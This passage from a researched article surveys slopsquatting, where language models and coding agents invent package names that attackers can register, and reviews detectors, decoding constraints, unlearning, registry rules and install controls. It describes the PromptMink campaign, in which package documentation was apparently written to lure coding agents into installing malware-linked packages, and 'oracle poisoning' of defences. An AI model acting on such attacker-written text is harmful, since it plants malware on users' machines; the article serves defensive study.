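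An agent can look up every package before installing it, which few people do. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* describes a test in which researchers gave ordinary language models 100 web-development tasks, then ran the ten tasks with the most invented names on coding agents. Agents that could reason at length and search the web invented about half as many names. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, did best when connected to live package registries, but still invented a few. The real benefit is probably smaller than these results suggest, because the researchers chose the tasks on which the ordinary models did worst. Some of those poor results were presumably due to chance, so a second run would tend to produce fewer invented names even without any tools.

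*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, July 2026) extended the idea from packages to code repositories and agent skills, under the name "HalluSquatting". Its headline rates of 85% for repositories and 100% for skills are maximums for particular names and models. Without search tools, six models gave the wrong address in 92.4% of answers about popular repositories created in 2025, but in only 0.9% of answers about well-known repositories from 2013 to 2018. About 27% of the answers about the recent repositories pointed to an account that anyone could have registered. In tests, one coding agent gave the correct address 93.4% of the time when it searched the web first, and a wrong one 99.1% of the time when it didn't. For skills, 127 of 140 install requests led to an unregistered name, but the researchers had chosen the 14 skills for their confusing names. They informed the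 affected vendors before publication.

Checking that a package name exists does little to stop an attack, because a name an attacker has registered passes the check. The check can still stop an agent from writing an unregistered name into a file that others will follow later. It is more useful to find out who published the package and when, and whether those details fit the project it claims to belong to. Durnas recommends this and warns against relying on download counts, since malicious packages can also have regular downloads.

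A coding agent that reads about a package before installing it may be reading text that an attacker wrote for it. In the PromptMink campaign, which ReversingLabs attributes to a North Korean group, attackers published working cryptocurrency packages with detailed, boastful documentation. These packages depended on others that contained malware. On 28 February 2026, a commit that lists Claude Opus as co-author added one of the cryptocurrency packages to a trading project. A developer may have told the model to use it, but ReversingLabs thinks the documentation was aimed at coding agents looking for a package that fits their task. Looking up the package would not have helped much, because it existed and worked as documented.

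## Defences in the model, the registry and the install step

### Why an existence check fails

The simplest defence is to look up each package name in the registry and reject any that isn't there. This works only until somebody registers the name. Checking PyPI for huggingface-cli would have exposed the mistake before Lanyado's upload, but afterwards the check would have approved the name, even though it had become dangerous to install.

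A lookup can also miss a wrong name when there is no attacker. The Python package tabula-py extracts tables from PDF files, and programs import it with "import tabula". A model that confuses the two names may suggest "pip install tabula", which installs an unrelated, harmless package. The program then fails because the PDF functions are missing. A lookup shows only that the name is registered, so tabula passes just as malware would.

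In August 2026 Akash Raj and Sargam Sahu described a two-layer detector in *Names Can Hurt*. The first layer flags any name that PyPI doesn't have. The second runs a classifier on the remaining names, using ten features of the name and the listing, such as the name's similarity to popular packages, the number of maintainers and whether the listing links to GitHub. The number of maintainers and the GitHub link supplied 82% of the classifier's signal. A rule that flags a package only if it has neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link did about as well as the classifier, although each test contained at most 12 hallucinated packages. An attacker can easily add a link, and Raj and Sahu did not test the detector against packages with convincing listings.

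The detector flagged 179 of 823 package mentions, and 90 of those flags were for names already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu conclude that an existence check alone would miss half of the hallucinations, but that estimate is probably too high. One name, pil, accounts for 36 of the 90 flags, and faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage account for another 18. Programmers import real packages under all six names (the image library Pillow, for example, is imported as PIL), and the detector reads import lines as well as install commands. Up to 54 of the 90 flags may therefore be for correct code. Raj and Sahu have not checked every package behind the remaining flags, so some of those packages may be legitimate too.

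They accepted some of these false alarms for the sake of security. The detector has a table that translates 24 module names into package names, but it uses the table only when PyPI has no package under the module's name. If it always used the table, a package that an attacker had registered under a module's name could pass for the real one.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a probability that the package is hallucinated or an attacker's. A name missing from PyPI scores 0.98. A package that first appeared within the last 180 days scores 0.40 if it has only one release, 0.30 if the author field is empty, and 0.25 if the summary is empty or a single word. If several of these apply, the highest score counts. Each score changes as people review the flags. For example, the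 empty-author score starts at 3/(3 + 7) = 0.30 and falls to 3/(3 + 8) = 0.27 after one false alarm.

The starting scores for existing packages are educated guesses. In a test on 1,734 code samples, the extra rules flagged ten samples that a lookup had passed, but all ten flags came from two packages, and the researchers do not claim that either is malicious. In early 2024 huggingface-cli was new and apparently had a single release, so it would have scored 0.40. That score is high enough for review by a person, but below 0.5, the researchers' example of a threshold for blocking.

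### Changing what the model writes

In their 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues tried three ways to stop DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B from inventing package names. For retrieval, they built a database from the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages and added the five most relevant entries to each prompt. For self-checking, they asked the model whether the packages it had named were valid and, if it answered no, made it try again, up to five times. For fine-tuning, they trained the models further on their own earlier answers, with the invented names removed.

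| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder: names invented | CodeLlama: names invented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Self-checking hardly helped CodeLlama, which tended to call almost any package valid. Fine-tuning reduced invented packages the most, but it made the models worse at programming. CodeLlama's score on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. DeepSeek's fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, a loss few developers would accept in exchange for fewer invented packages.

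Asking a second model may not help if it is closely related to the first. When Llama 3.1 8B kept producing flagged names for a prompt, Raj and Sahu passed the prompt to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which failed on 71 of 85 such prompts. Some of those failures may be false alarms, though, because "import PIL" is correct code that any competent model would write. Raj and Sahu did not try a model from another company.

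Djire and colleagues compared seven remedies that need no retraining, on eight small models and four programming languages. Retrieval did best on average, cutting the share of invented names from 29.7% to 18.1%. But in JavaScript it made seven of the eight models worse and raised the average rate by 12.7 percentage points, perhaps because of a poor search index for npm. Always choosing the most likely next token cut the overall rate to 25.6% and best balanced reducing invented names with keeping recommendations useful. But it also makes a model's answers more predictable, so an attacker could find the remaining invented names more easily.

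The remedies did much worse when the prompt already contained a fake package name. Retrieval or self-checking usually gave the lowest rate of invented names, but in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and language, more than 40% of the names were still invented even with the best remedy. An agent faces a similar problem when it loads a skill that contains a wrong name, as with react-codeshift.

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) prevents a model from writing an unlisted package name in an install command. Only after the model writes "pip install" does the program start checking each possible next token against a list of 706,618 PyPI names. It sets a token's probability to zero if no listed name starts with what the model has written of the name plus that token. The model can end the name only where a listed name ends. If the list held only numpy and numba, a model that had written "num"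 could only complete it as one of those two names.

The five small models in the test invented no package names after "pip install", and their answers took 7% to 28% longer. The design guarantees that no names are invented, so what the models wrote instead matters more. A model that can't write its preferred name may write the name of a real package that doesn't do the job, and the researchers did not measure how often this happened. HumanEval scores stayed the same, but its problems ask for short functions and seldom need an install command, so the restriction would rarely have applied. The researchers also did not test requirements files or coding agents.

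Liu and colleagues at Zhejiang University edited the models themselves. They estimated which parts of a model most affected its preference for invented names over real ones, chose the top five, and trained small additions to those parts on 50 prompts. On other prompts that had often produced invented names, the average rate across three models fell from 44% to 15%. The edit worked less well on other tasks. The rate fell from 33% to 22% when the models wrote install commands, and from 26% to 23% when they wrote whole programs. HumanEval scores changed by less than 1.5 points. Some competing methods reached a rate of zero, but only because the models had almost stopped recommending packages.

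In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen and colleagues try to get the benefit of fine-tuning without the damage. Their method, adaptive unlearning, runs in a loop. The model answers a prompt, a program checks the package names against a list from PyPI, and training then adjusts the model to reduce

L = L_real + 1.25 × L_invented + L_other.

L_real falls as the real names in the answer become more likely, and L_invented falls as the invented ones become less likely. L_other keeps the rest of the text close to what the model already writes. When the researchers left this term out, the model's coding ability got much worse. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the loop continues.

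The rate fell from 21.2% to 2.6% in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 27.8% to 6.1% in a 16-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's average coding score rose from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger one's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%, a much smaller loss than DeepSeek's in 2024. However, the researchers trained on only 20 prompts, and the 40 test prompts were rewordings of the same 20 tasks, so the results don't show how well the method would work on new tasks.

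PackMonitor and adaptive unlearning both treat any registered name as real, so an attacker can exploit them by registering an invented name in advance. PackMonitor would allow the name, and adaptive unlearning would do worse by training the model to recommend it more often. Churilov notes that Spracklen and colleagues recognise this danger, which they call "oracle poisoning". It should be rare if only about 1% of invented names become packages within six months, but attackers would presumably pick the names that models repeat most.

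The Zhejiang group's method is less exposed because it counts a package as valid only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff. If an attacker registered a name after studying the finished model, the method would still count it as invented, but it would also reject every legitimate new package. PackMonitor could get similar protection by using an old package list, but its developers recommend regular updates, which would add attackers' packages along with legitimate ones.

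None of these studies tested its remedy on the leading commercial models of 2026. Model editing and unlearning need access to a model's weights, and PackMonitor needs control over how the model chooses tokens, so users of a closed model would have to rely on the company that runs it to apply these methods. Users can add retrieval or a package check themselves.

### What registries can block

PyPI keeps a list of names that nobody can register. It also ignores capitalization and treats hyphens, underscores and dots as equivalent, so an invented name that differs from a real one only in these ways leads to the real package. Neither rule stopped Lanyado from registering huggingface-cli, which was evidently not on the list and differs from huggingface_hub by more than punctuation.

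When npm removes malware, it puts a harmless package called a security-holding placeholder under the same name. This keeps other attackers from taking the name, but only after somebody has found the malware. It is safer than a placeholder like Lanyado's because users don't have to trust a private account holder. Prohibiting a name has the further advantage that the install fails, so the user learns that the name is wrong. With a placeholder, the install succeeds and the wrong name can stay in a project's files.

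Other rules protect whole groups of names. On npm, only the owner of a prefix such as @ember, called a scope, can publish under it. An attacker therefore can't register an invented name in someone else's scope, but this doesn't help users who leave the scope out, as many who downloaded openapi-generator-cli probably did. Reserved prefixes like those of the .NET registry would have stopped Lanyado from registering huggingface-cli if PyPI had offered them and Hugging Face had reserved "huggingface". However, they could also prevent independent developers from using the prefix for packages that work with Hugging Face's tools.

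Go identifies packages by web address, which similarly stops attackers from publishing an invented package under someone else's GitHub account. But if the model also invents the account, anyone can register it.

PyPI's security team and Socket checked these protections against the list of shared names that Churilov sent them in April 2026. PyPI replied that its rules left 41 of the Python names open to registration. Churilov had reported 109 shared Python names, although the stored data contain 121. Socket found that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names. Of the other six, four belonged to Ember's scope, one was already a package and one was a security-holding placeholder.

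More than half of the names on that list were therefore already unavailable for registration. The same may not be true of invented names in general, because the list contained only names that all five models shared, and some turned out not to be hallucinations. PyPI did not say which 41 names were open to registration, so the number still open on the corrected list is unknown. Prohibiting 41 names would take little work, and several models may suggest these names to their users. Prohibiting every invented name would be much harder, because five models produced 2,282 in one study, and some are sensible names that a developer might want for a real package.

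Logs of failed installs could help a registry choose which names to prohibit. If many unrelated users suddenly request a package that doesn't exist, they probably got the name from a model or a bad tutorial. But the same logs would help attackers choose names to register, and would be more useful to them than questioning models because the logs record real install attempts. The logs could also reveal the names of companies' private packages, which would make dependency confusion easier.

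Registries can avoid most of this risk by keeping the logs private and using them only to update the prohibited list. Staff would still have to interpret the request counts carefully, since one broken script on an automated test machine can request the same missing package thousands of times.

### Controls at the install step

Some organisations let developers install packages only from an approved list, usually through an internal registry. This would have stopped a first install of huggingface-cli in early 2024 unless a reviewer had approved the package. A careless reviewer might have approved it because the name matched a real tool from a well-known company, but anyone who opened the package would have found it empty. Approving packages by popularity would be quicker but less safe, since Lanyado's package had thousands of downloads within three months. Approved lists are probably the most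 reliable of the install controls, but reviewing every new package is a lot of work for a small team.

A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a cryptographic hash of each file, so that later installs fetch the same files. It would not have stopped the first install of huggingface-cli, because it does not check whether a package should be there. If a developer had added the package, the lockfile would have recorded it, and colleagues installing from that lockfile would have got it too. But if someone had later stolen Lanyado's password and published a malicious version 0.2, projects locked to version 0.1 would have kept the empty version until somebody updated them.

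A waiting period makes the installer ignore releases less than, say, a week old, which gives security companies time to find malware. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, added such a setting in September 2025, and the Python installer uv can ignore files uploaded after a chosen date. A one-week wait would have blocked huggingface-cli for only the first week of the three months in which Lanyado counted downloads. That package was harmless, so scanners had no malware to find. A malicious package might have been found and removed within the week, so waiting periods are probably more useful against real attacks than this example suggests. They would have been less effective against PhantomRaven, whose harmful code came from an outside web address rather than the npm release.

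Human approval would have stopped the install only if the person had checked the package as well as the command. "pip install huggingface-cli" looks right to anyone who knows the tool, and someone approving dozens of agent commands a day is unlikely to question it. Approval would work better if the agent showed the package's age, publisher and description beside the command. For huggingface-cli, it would have shown a package a few weeks old, from an unfamiliar account, with no description. Asking only about packages that are new to the project would also reduce the number of requests people have to read.

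Isolation can limit the damage from a malicious package, though it would not have prevented the install either. An agent can work in a container, a closed-off environment on the same machine, that holds no passwords or access keys and can reach only a few internet addresses. Malware in the container has little to steal and few places to send it. The protection ends when the agent's work leaves the container. If the agent has added the package to the project's requirements file, the next developer to set up the project may install it on an ordinary laptop that holds their passwords and keys.
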